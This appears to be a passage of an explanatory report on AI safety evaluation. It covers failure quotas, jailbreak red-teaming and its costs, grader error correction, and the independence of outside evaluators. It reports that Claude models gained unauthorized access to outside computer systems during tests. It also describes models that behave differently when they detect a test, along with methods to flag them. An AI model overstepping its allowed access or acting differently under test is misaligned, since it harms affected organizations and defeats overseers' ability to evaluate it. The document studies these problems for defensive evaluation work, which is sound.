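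AI graders that score outputs from 1 to 5 also produce many ties. In the invented table of 100 outputs near the beginning, seven scored 1 and eight scored 2. A 10% quota would fail all seven outputs that scored 1 and three of the eight that scored 2, but the scores give no basis for choosing which three. Five of those eight break the standard. An absolute rule that fails every output scoring 2 or less would catch all five but wrongly fail the other three. The quota, choosing three of the eight at random, would catch about two of the five on average.

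## Red teams with a target number of failures

A red team with a quota has a set number of failures to find. A grader who falls short of a quota can only change verdicts, but a red team can attack the model again, and may find real failures that a less persistent team would have missed.

If one attempt in 50 gets past a model's safeguards, a team that must find three failures will need 150 attempts on average, and all three failures will be real. This is a good argument for giving red teams a target, because too little effort can make a model look safer than it is.

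The argument gets weaker as failures become rarer. If one attempt in 5,000 succeeds, finding three failures takes 15,000 attempts on average, and a team with a deadline may loosen its definition of a failure instead. If the model has no such failures, the team can reach the target only by loosening the definition.

### Targets for effort and targets for findings

An evaluator can instead set a target for effort, such as hours worked, attempts made or areas covered. The team can meet this target however safe the model is, so they have no reason to invent failures. If 2,000 independent attempts at one kind of attack all fail, the evaluator has still learned, with about 95% confidence, that the attack succeeds less than 0.15% of the time.

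A findings target can be just as informative if the team records how many attempts it made. Suppose two teams each stop at their tenth failure, one after 200 attempts and the other after 2,000. The standard estimate of the failure rate is (failures − 1)/(attempts − 1), which gives about 4.5% for the first model and 0.45% for the second, a difference that readers can't see from the failure counts alone. The formula subtracts one because the search always ends on a failure, which makes failures/attempts slightly too high.

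Like Gray Swan's rates, both figures measure how well a model resists a particular kind of attack. Neither is the model's failure rate in ordinary use, because red teams look for weak points.

Some red teams already measure effort in hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says the team took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests. The number of hours depends on the team's skill, but measuring it doesn't give the team a reason to exaggerate what it found.

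### When a grader's mistakes count as findings

Red teams that make thousands of attempts usually rely on AI graders to decide which ones worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether these graders are reliable. The researchers tried five methods of getting four open models to help with 100 harmful tasks. One AI grader flagged responses as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of the flagged responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

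Human raters considered only 1,437 of the responses harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.) A red team that needed 100 findings and trusted this grader would have had about 22 real ones. The human raters weren't especially demanding, since they counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to help, even if its instructions would not have worked.

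The researchers then tested four other AI graders on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from this set. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. One of them, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, at telling harmful Llama-3.1-8B responses from harmless ones. A score of 0.5 is random guessing. No threshold could have made JailJudge reliable, and combining several graders didn't produce a reliable one either.

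The comparison with a coin flip somewhat exaggerates how bad these graders are. The test included only responses that one AI grader had already judged harmful, so it had few easy cases such as flat refusals. The graders were also older models, and newer ones may do better.

Still, graders will probably do worse on red-team outputs than on ordinary ones. Developers usually check graders on typical harmful and harmless responses, but an attack can make a model produce garbled text that looks like neither. Models also differ in how they write, and some subjects are harder to judge. Subtle propaganda, for example, is harder to recognize than explicit violence.

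Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. One of the attacks tried a single request up to 10,000 times, which would produce about ten false findings even if the model never complied. In one comparison, this attack appeared to be the most successful, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false flags.

Most safety graders are too lenient, but they can still overstate the number of failures when real ones are rare, such as when nearly all of a red team's attacks are unsuccessful. A target number of findings then gives the team little reason to check whether flagged responses are real failures. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request, but a team with a target has an incentive to stop at the first flag and move on to the next request.

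### Paying people to find bugs

Software companies and open-source projects have long paid outsiders to find faults. In a bug bounty, anyone can report a security flaw and receive a reward if the flaw is real. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ran a bounty from 2019 until the end of January 2026.

By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports to curl had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were worthless text written by AI. When the developers closed their bug bounty, they wrote that it gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

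The curl project continued to accept reports without paying for them. In April 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem. About 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the rewards may have helped. But people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

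Google kept its rewards but in March 2026 began to require stronger proof for some reports about open-source software, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Many AI-written reports had described imaginary ways to trigger a bug, or bugs that hardly affected security. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty program. ITPro quoted Google as saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid, and Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, wrote that they had overwhelmed reviewers. Requiring proof doesn't save reviewers much time if they still have to check each report for it.

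Real findings can also arrive faster than they can be fixed. The Internet Bug Bounty had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, mostly for discovering flaws. It paused new submissions in spring 2026, with its operator, HackerOne, citing the balance between new findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. A red team that reports 500 minor failures could similarly delay work on three serious ones.

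Bug bounties are only loosely comparable to findings targets. If a red team with a target finds nothing, it has failed at its job, while a bounty hunter who finds nothing loses some time. But a hired red team has a reputation to protect, whereas a bounty hunter who is banned for sending junk can open a new account.

A more important difference is who checks the findings. At curl, the developers judged every report, so invalid ones wasted their time but did not become official vulnerabilities. A red team that judges its own findings could put invalid ones straight into a safety report.

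### Ordering police to write tickets

Police ticket targets are a closer parallel, because a supervisor sets a number and employees have to reach it. Reeves (2024), in *Multitasking, Incentives, and Police Officer Behavior*, studied nearly nine years of records from the Washington State Patrol, which generally expected its troopers to record eight to ten traffic violations per shift. The targets increased activity. When troopers moved to an area with a higher target, they recorded about half a violation more per shift for each extra violation in the target.

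Reeves also compared troopers who just missed their monthly target with those who just met it. Those who missed it recorded more violations the next month, but much of the increase was in minor matters such as licenses, equipment and paperwork. They were also 1.4 percentage points more likely to file a crash report more than a week after the crash. Courts dismissed more tickets in counties where troopers concentrated more on enforcement, though this is only a correlation.

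A red team with a findings target could likewise collect minor failures and neglect work that doesn't count towards the target, such as finding out why an attack succeeded or testing whether a fix holds. But real minor violations are almost unlimited on Washington's roads, while a red team that attacks a well-defended model may not find even minor failures, so it could be more tempted to report false ones.

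Some police officers do invent tickets. Inside Investigator describes a Connecticut case in which investigators determined that four state troopers had created hundreds of fake ones. A target can also reduce activity. Petersen (1974) found that an informal quota in one traffic division limited how many tickets each officer wrote. A red team that reaches its number early might save further findings for the next quarter, leaving real dangers unreported for months.

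Removing a target doesn't necessarily remove the pressure. *The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) examined highway patrols in four states that restricted ticket quotas between 2010 and 2015. Officers wrote slightly more tickets afterwards, but their searches found contraband more often, so the quality of their work may have improved.

The New York City police department continued to judge officers partly by their numbers after a 2010 ban on quotas, but called the numbers "performance goals". Edwards and Rushin also suggest that publishing each officer's figures within a department creates competition that works much like a quota. A company that regularly compares its red teams' finding counts could have the same problem without setting a target.

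### How a red team could game its target

The easiest way to reach a target number of failures is to report trivial ones. A team that needs 50 could fill most of the list with answers that were a little too blunt or lacked a recommended warning. It could also report one fault many times, or test only the model's weakest area.

Supporters of a target can reply that managers should weight findings by severity, remove duplicates and have someone outside the team confirm each finding. If a model's help with a chemical weapon counts for 50 points and a missing warning for one, a team gains little by collecting missing warnings. But the weights also give the team a reason to exaggerate severity, so an outsider should assign them too.

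Duplicate failures are harder to identify in AI models than in software. In software, two bug reports usually describe the same fault if one repair fixes both, but a developer may not know which change to a model would stop a particular attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 basic techniques that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A team that finds one effective technique could therefore produce hundreds of attacks that look different but exploit the same weakness.

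Independent confirmation is the most useful of the three safeguards because it can catch both invented findings and a grader's mistakes. It also takes the most work, as Google's reviewers discovered. Nextcloud, a maker of file-sharing software, moved some of that work to the people who report bugs. According to Heise's *Due to AI*, it suspended its rewards and now accepts only reports that the submitter has checked by hand and can support with screenshots.

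None of these measures stops a team from choosing the easiest area first. To prevent that, the evaluator has to specify how much effort each area should receive. If a model has fewer failures than the target number, strict checking only ensures that an honest team misses the target.

### The cost of breaking a model's safeguards

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, shows how an evaluator can compare models without a target number of findings. Timm and colleagues tried the same 1,500 attacks on the flagship models of four developers. They assembled 1,000 at random from their list of techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. They spread both sets roughly evenly over 23 basic approaches, so nobody could use all the attacks to refine one approach that worked.

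The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each attack first had to work on at least half of a small sample of requests in an area, then on at least half of a larger sample. It counted as a success only if it then worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that area. Timm and colleagues then estimated the average cost of finding one such attack by random search, correcting for near-duplicates.

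| Model | Successes in 1,000 random attacks | Successes in 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

If FAR.AI had told its team to find ten successful attacks on each model, the team would have needed about 160 attempts on Grok 4.5 and 560 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at the success rates of the random search, and would have reported ten for both. On the other two models, it would have made all 1,500 attempts without success. To report ten for those as well, it would have had to lower the 75% requirement, and all four models would then have looked equally weak.

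A single target for each model would also hide differences between areas. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a successful cyber attack on Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find, while none of the expert's biology attacks met the 75% requirement. The older Grok 4.3 had failed ten times in biology. A team that filled its quota with cyber attacks would have missed the improvement in biology.

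Timm and colleagues also compared their automated grader with human verdicts on 600 responses. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Even this low rate of false alarms would be a problem for a team that counted single responses. If 100 of 10,000 attempts really succeeded, the grader would catch about 76 of them and add about 228 false ones. Requiring an attack to work on most requests in an area makes a false success much less likely, unless the attack produces a style of response that the grader wrongly counts as a success every time.

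Requiring the same number of attempts doesn't guarantee equal effort. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks succeeded, compared with 6% of the random ones, so a team could meet a target of 1,000 attempts with attacks that had little chance of working. FAR.AI avoided this problem by using the same attacks on every model.

The costs assume access to FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. The two stronger models may also be easier to break than they appear in the table, because the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3% even when none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but can be especially effective against well-defended models.

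## Ways to correct leniency without fixing the failure share

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can correct the reported failure rate without changing any verdicts. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for this in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI graders.

Let p be the true failure rate, c the share of failing outputs that the grader catches, and f the share of sound outputs that it wrongly fails. The share of all outputs that the grader flags as failing is then

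flagged share = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

true rate = (flagged share − false-fail rate) / (catch rate − false-fail rate)

The lenient grader in the bell-curve example catches 15.9% of the failing outputs, wrongly fails 0.62% of the sound ones and flags 2.15% of all outputs. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is (2.15 − 0.62) / (15.9 − 0.62), or 10%, which is the true rate. If the true rate doubled, the grader would flag about 3.7% of outputs and the estimate would rise to 20%, while a 10% quota would still give 10%.

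The correction fixes only the overall failure rate. Out of 1,000 outputs, this grader passes about 980, and the formula shows that about 84 of those should have failed, but not which ones. The corrected rate is enough to compare two models or decide whether one is safe to release, but an engineer who wants to fix the failures still has to find them.

### Too few labels, or the wrong ones

The evaluator can only estimate the two error rates, by testing the lenient grader on outputs whose correct verdicts are known. Suppose the test uses 50 failing outputs and 200 sound ones. On average the grader would catch eight of the 50 and wrongly fail one of the 200, but the counts in a single test often differ from these averages by chance. Each row below changes one error rate and leaves the other at its true value.

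| Result of the test | Estimated failure rate (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|
| Catches 5 of 50 failing outputs | 16.3% |
| Catches 11 of 50 failing outputs | 7.2% |
| Wrongly fails 0 of 200 sound outputs | 13.5% |
| Wrongly fails 3 of 200 sound outputs | 4.5% |
| Wrongly fails 5 of 200 sound outputs | −2.6% |

The impossible negative rate would occur in only about one test in a hundred. The others could easily happen by chance, since the grader would catch five or fewer, or eleven or more, of the failing outputs in a third of such tests.

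The estimates swing this much because the grader is so lenient. The formula divides by the catch rate minus the false-fail rate, which here is only about 0.15, so it multiplies any error in the numerator by more than six. A stricter grader that caught 80% of failures and wrongly failed 5% of sound outputs would need less correction, and the formula would multiply the error by only 1.3.

Labels from the wrong kind of output are a worse problem because collecting more of them doesn't help. If the 50 failing outputs were blatant and the grader caught half of them, the formula would put the true rate at about 3%. This could easily happen, since Mahmud's graders missed three times as many real hardware bugs as artificial ones.

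The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased when Lee and colleagues simulated test sets with a larger or smaller share of correct responses than the labeled set. A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, became biased. It adds the average gap between human and AI verdicts to the AI's reported rate. With Rogan–Gladen, an evaluator can therefore measure a grader's errors on one model and correct its verdicts on a much safer one, as long as the two models fail in similar ways.

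### When counting by hand is better

A correction needs human labels, but the same people could instead label a random sample of outputs and count the failures. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for which method estimates the failure rate more precisely. It favors the correction only when the grader is accurate enough, and the required accuracy rises as failures become rarer. If a grader is equally accurate on failing and sound outputs and can judge an unlimited number of them, it must be at least 85% accurate when half of the outputs fail, about 93% when 10% fail, and about 98% when 2% fail.

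The lenient grader in the example is far below that standard, and the evaluator would do better to ignore it. With 1,000 labeled outputs, counting the failures directly would give a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Using the same labels to correct the grader would give about 5.6 points.

None of seven AI judges met the standard on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark. The 95% intervals for the corrected estimates on Chatbot Arena contained the human result 95–99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be useless for checking whether a model fails 1% or 3% of the time.

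*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, by finding the combination that makes all the human and AI verdicts most likely. The human labels then count as direct evidence of the failure rate as well as of the grader's errors.

With few labels, such a method can produce implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues prevent this by restricting each rate to a range calculated from the labeled outputs. For example, if a grader caught eight of 50 failing outputs, its estimated catch rate would have to lie between about 11% and 23%. These are 75% ranges, so they will exclude the true value fairly often. The researchers accept some bias to get steadier estimates.

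The gains are modest. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when it also allowed the grader's error rates to vary with its confidence. A 30% reduction in squared error makes a typical error about 16% smaller. The benefit was largest when labels were scarce.

### Learning from models that people have already labeled

Jain and colleagues used human labels for some models to help correct the graders' verdicts on all of them. Each of their 14 graders had judged feedback from all 14 models, which gave 196 acceptance rates. They treated each rate as depending on three unknowns: the share of the model's feedback that was valid, the grader's accuracy on valid feedback, and its accuracy on invalid feedback. They estimated the 42 unknowns by regression, using the models with human labels to keep the graders' estimated error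 rates realistic.

Without any labeled models, the regression was off by up to 15.8 percentage points. One labeled model was enough to match the best voting method. With five, the largest error was 1.2 points, averaged over the six ways of holding out one labeled model for testing. That is a large improvement, but the share of invalid feedback ranged only from about 5% to 13%, so an error of 1.2 points could still be a quarter of a good model's failure rate.

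Labeling the feedback of five models took roughly 200 hours. The method also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model. If a new model made subtler mistakes than the old ones, that assumption would be false, and the method would underestimate the new model's failure rate.

The voting method does change individual verdicts. Jain and colleagues marked feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 graders rejected it. This rule caught 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% under a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It makes the group stricter without fixing how much feedback must fail, but choosing four as the cutoff also required human labels. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 graders, so no voting rule could have caught all of it.

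### Planting items with known answers

Evaluators can also measure a grader during the evaluation itself by including known-answer items, which are outputs whose correct verdicts they already know. Airport security has long tested screeners this way. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag, and a message reveals the test after the screener responds. Managers learn what share of the planted threats each screener catches, which they couldn't learn from real bombs because there are almost none.

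Planted threats may also make screeners more alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely see a failure start to expect a pass. Adding known failures to a human grader's batch counters that expectation and, unlike a quota, gives the grader real failures to find.

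An AI safety evaluator could mix outputs known to be failing and outputs known to be sound into every batch. The sound ones are needed because a grader who failed everything would catch every planted failure. The evaluator can then use the grader's error rates on the two kinds of output to correct the measured failure rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, move the grader's threshold, or replace the grader.

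Planting test outputs in the live batch also measures leniency that appears only when something depends on the rating, as in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment. A separate trial could miss this leniency. The method works only if graders can't tell the planted outputs from the real ones.

Good planted failures are hard to obtain. An output written to be harmful may be easier to recognize than one a model produces by accident. Real past failures are more realistic, but graders may remember them, and an AI grader may have seen published ones in training. The evaluator also has to find enough of them. If 1% of outputs fail, collecting 50 failures from a random sample means having experts label about 5,000 outputs.

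### Estimating how severe each grader is

When several people grade the same outputs, a statistical model can estimate how strict each grader is separately from how bad each output is. Examination boards have used such models since the 1980s, when John Michael Linacre extended an older model of test questions to include the severity of the examiner. In the simplest version, the log-odds that a grader fails an output equal the badness of the output plus the severity of the grader.

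Suppose an average grader has an even chance of failing a borderline output. A grader one unit more lenient fails it 27% of the time, and a grader one unit stricter fails it 73% of the time. If an output is clearly bad and the average grader fails it 95% of the time, those two graders fail it 88% and 98% of the time, respectively. A grader's severity therefore matters most for borderline outputs, and an evaluator can adjust for it by estimating how an average grader would have judged each one.

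The adjustment works only if the graders' assignments overlap. If each output has only one grader, few fails in a batch could be due to a lenient grader or good outputs. The model also estimates graders' leniency only relative to each other. It would predict exactly the same verdicts if every grader were one unit more lenient and every output one unit worse, so it can't be used to detect leniency that all the graders share. Known-answer items can reveal shared leniency because they fix the badness of some outputs in advance.

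*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a related method that leaves out graders to analyze how 192 AI models did on eight safety benchmarks. In its equation, the probability that a model gives the safe response depends on the model's ability, the difficulty of the prompt and how sharply the prompt separates better models from worse ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues include no term for grader severity. Each benchmark came with its own grader, such as an AI judge or a rule that searches for certain phrases, and they took its verdicts as given. If a benchmark's grader is lenient, its prompts will look easy. To distinguish lenient grading from easy prompts, several graders would have to judge the same responses.

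The study also found that about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97–99%. An evaluator could spend the savings on human labels. In addition, models with high scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless ones. A developer could therefore improve a safety score by making the model refuse more of everything, and no correction for leniency would reveal that.

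### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

All these methods treat leniency as an error to measure, but it may be what the client is paying for. In that case, the remedy is to change the grader's incentives. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half of the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the audits, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

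Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%, and many of their readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

A quota would have done little here unless the regulator had known how many plants should fail. Requiring auditors to fail at least 10% of plants would have raised the reported failure rate from 7% to 10%, when nearly 60% should have failed. The experiment set no quota, so the reported rate could rise as far as the evidence justified.

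The researchers changed several things together, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or re-checks. Re-checks alone would probably need stiff penalties. If an inspector repeats one audit in five and always detects a false pass, an auditor who cares only about money will be honest only if the penalty is more than five times the gain from cheating. Taking away the client's power to choose the auditor reduces that gain.

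Pollution was also easier to re-check than most AI outputs are. A second team could put an instrument in the same chimney, but two experts may disagree about whether an answer on drug doses withheld too much information.

### Outside evaluators of AI in late 2026

AI developers gave outside evaluators much more access in 2026, but mostly kept control over who evaluated them and what the public could see. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit, examine their most capable internal models. Ordinary pre-release evaluations were narrower. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

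Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before release. The risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by sending prompts.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company couldn't veto their conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

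The new terms were an improvement. The older terms, which still governed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), allowed Anthropic to block publication. Anthropic neither blocked the review nor redacted any of it, but an evaluator who knows that a client can block a report has a reason to soften it.

Two METR reports from November show what the access achieved. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. They were evidently free to disagree in public. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence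 that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers can't check the verdict themselves.

An evaluator's financial ties to the company it evaluates are a separate problem. In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it says that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. With that much business at stake, Accenture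 does not easily fit Anthropic's own criteria for independence, which include not holding equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally.

Unpaid evaluators can also have ties to the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Kampkötter and Sliwka's call center data make it reasonable to worry about familiarity, but they aren't evidence that METR has been lenient.

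These arrangements let evaluators see more but, unlike the Gujarat reforms, hardly change their incentives. Anthropic picks its evaluators, and no central fund pays them. The closest equivalent of the Indian re-checks would be for someone other than Anthropic to assign a second evaluator, with the same access, to repeat a random part of the work. Redactions wouldn't prevent this, because the second evaluator could see the evidence even if the public couldn't.

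### A fixed share for review

A fixed share is much easier to defend as a way to choose which outputs people review than as a way to choose which ones fail. An evaluator can send the most suspicious 10% of outputs to human experts, who can pass any number of them, including all of them if none is bad.

If the grader from the bell-curve example grades 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are real failures, and the experts make no mistakes, the review would find the following.

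| Most suspicious outputs reviewed | Real failures found | Sound outputs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 53 |
| 200 | 67 | 133 |
| 300 | 79 | 221 |

A 10% failure quota would have flagged the same 100 outputs and recorded all 53 sound ones as failures. The review clears those 53 but takes the experts' time.

It would still miss the 53 failures that looked harmless to the grader, so the experts should also check a random sample of the remaining outputs. If they reviewed the 100 most suspicious outputs and a random 200 of the other 900, they would find about 59 failures and could estimate the overall failure rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. Reviewing 300 outputs chosen at random would give an estimate about as precise, but they would find only about 30 failures.

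Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly used a fixed share to identify models that behave differently when they detect a test. They looked for odd patterns of answers, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones, and set the threshold to flag 10% of genuine models. They describe the 10% as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor would re-examine unnecessarily.

That threshold caught 80–100% of the models told to be extra cautious only on certain prompts. It caught just 35% of those told to be cautious throughout, because their answers were consistent. Since the researchers set the threshold using a reference group, the flagged share could rise above 10% if more models behaved oddly, which an exact quota would not allow.

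After Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests, Anthropic reviewed its records in two stages, without fixing the share of transcripts that had to count as failures. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. Even a quota of one failure per million transcripts would have required reviewers to report about 481 failures.

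A smaller scan in July had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Reviewing a larger share of the pool can't catch problems in outputs that were left out of it.

Human review can also bring leniency back if the experts care about the release. Or they may be too harsh, because they know that every output they review looked suspicious to the grader. Brown and colleagues found that AI graders often failed good work after reading a false claim that it was bad, and people may react similarly. Mixing in some outputs that didn't look suspicious, without marking which are which, would reduce this problem and also provide the random sample.

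### Setting the share from a labeled sample

Evaluators can also base a failure quota on evidence. If experts label 400 random outputs and find that 40 fail, the true failure rate is probably between 7% and 13%, so a 10% quota for the next batch is reasonable. This avoids most of the errors that a badly chosen quota would force.

But the labeled sample already shows how often the model fails. The quota only helps choose which of the other outputs to fail, and in the bell-curve example, more than half of those choices were wrong. The quota also goes out of date when the next model fails at a different rate, so someone has to keep labeling new samples.

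Keeping the threshold fixed and letting the failure share vary works better. In the example, the threshold that fails 10% of the current model's outputs would fail about 8% if the true rate fell to 5%, and about 14% if it rose to 20%. The failure share changes less than the true rate, but the Rogan–Gladen formula can recover the true rate from it, using the error rates at that threshold.

A fixed failure share has one advantage over a fixed threshold. If a new version of an AI grader scores everything half a point higher, the threshold becomes more lenient, while a quota still fails the same outputs. But an evaluator can detect the shift by having the new version score the old known-answer items, and then raise the threshold to match.
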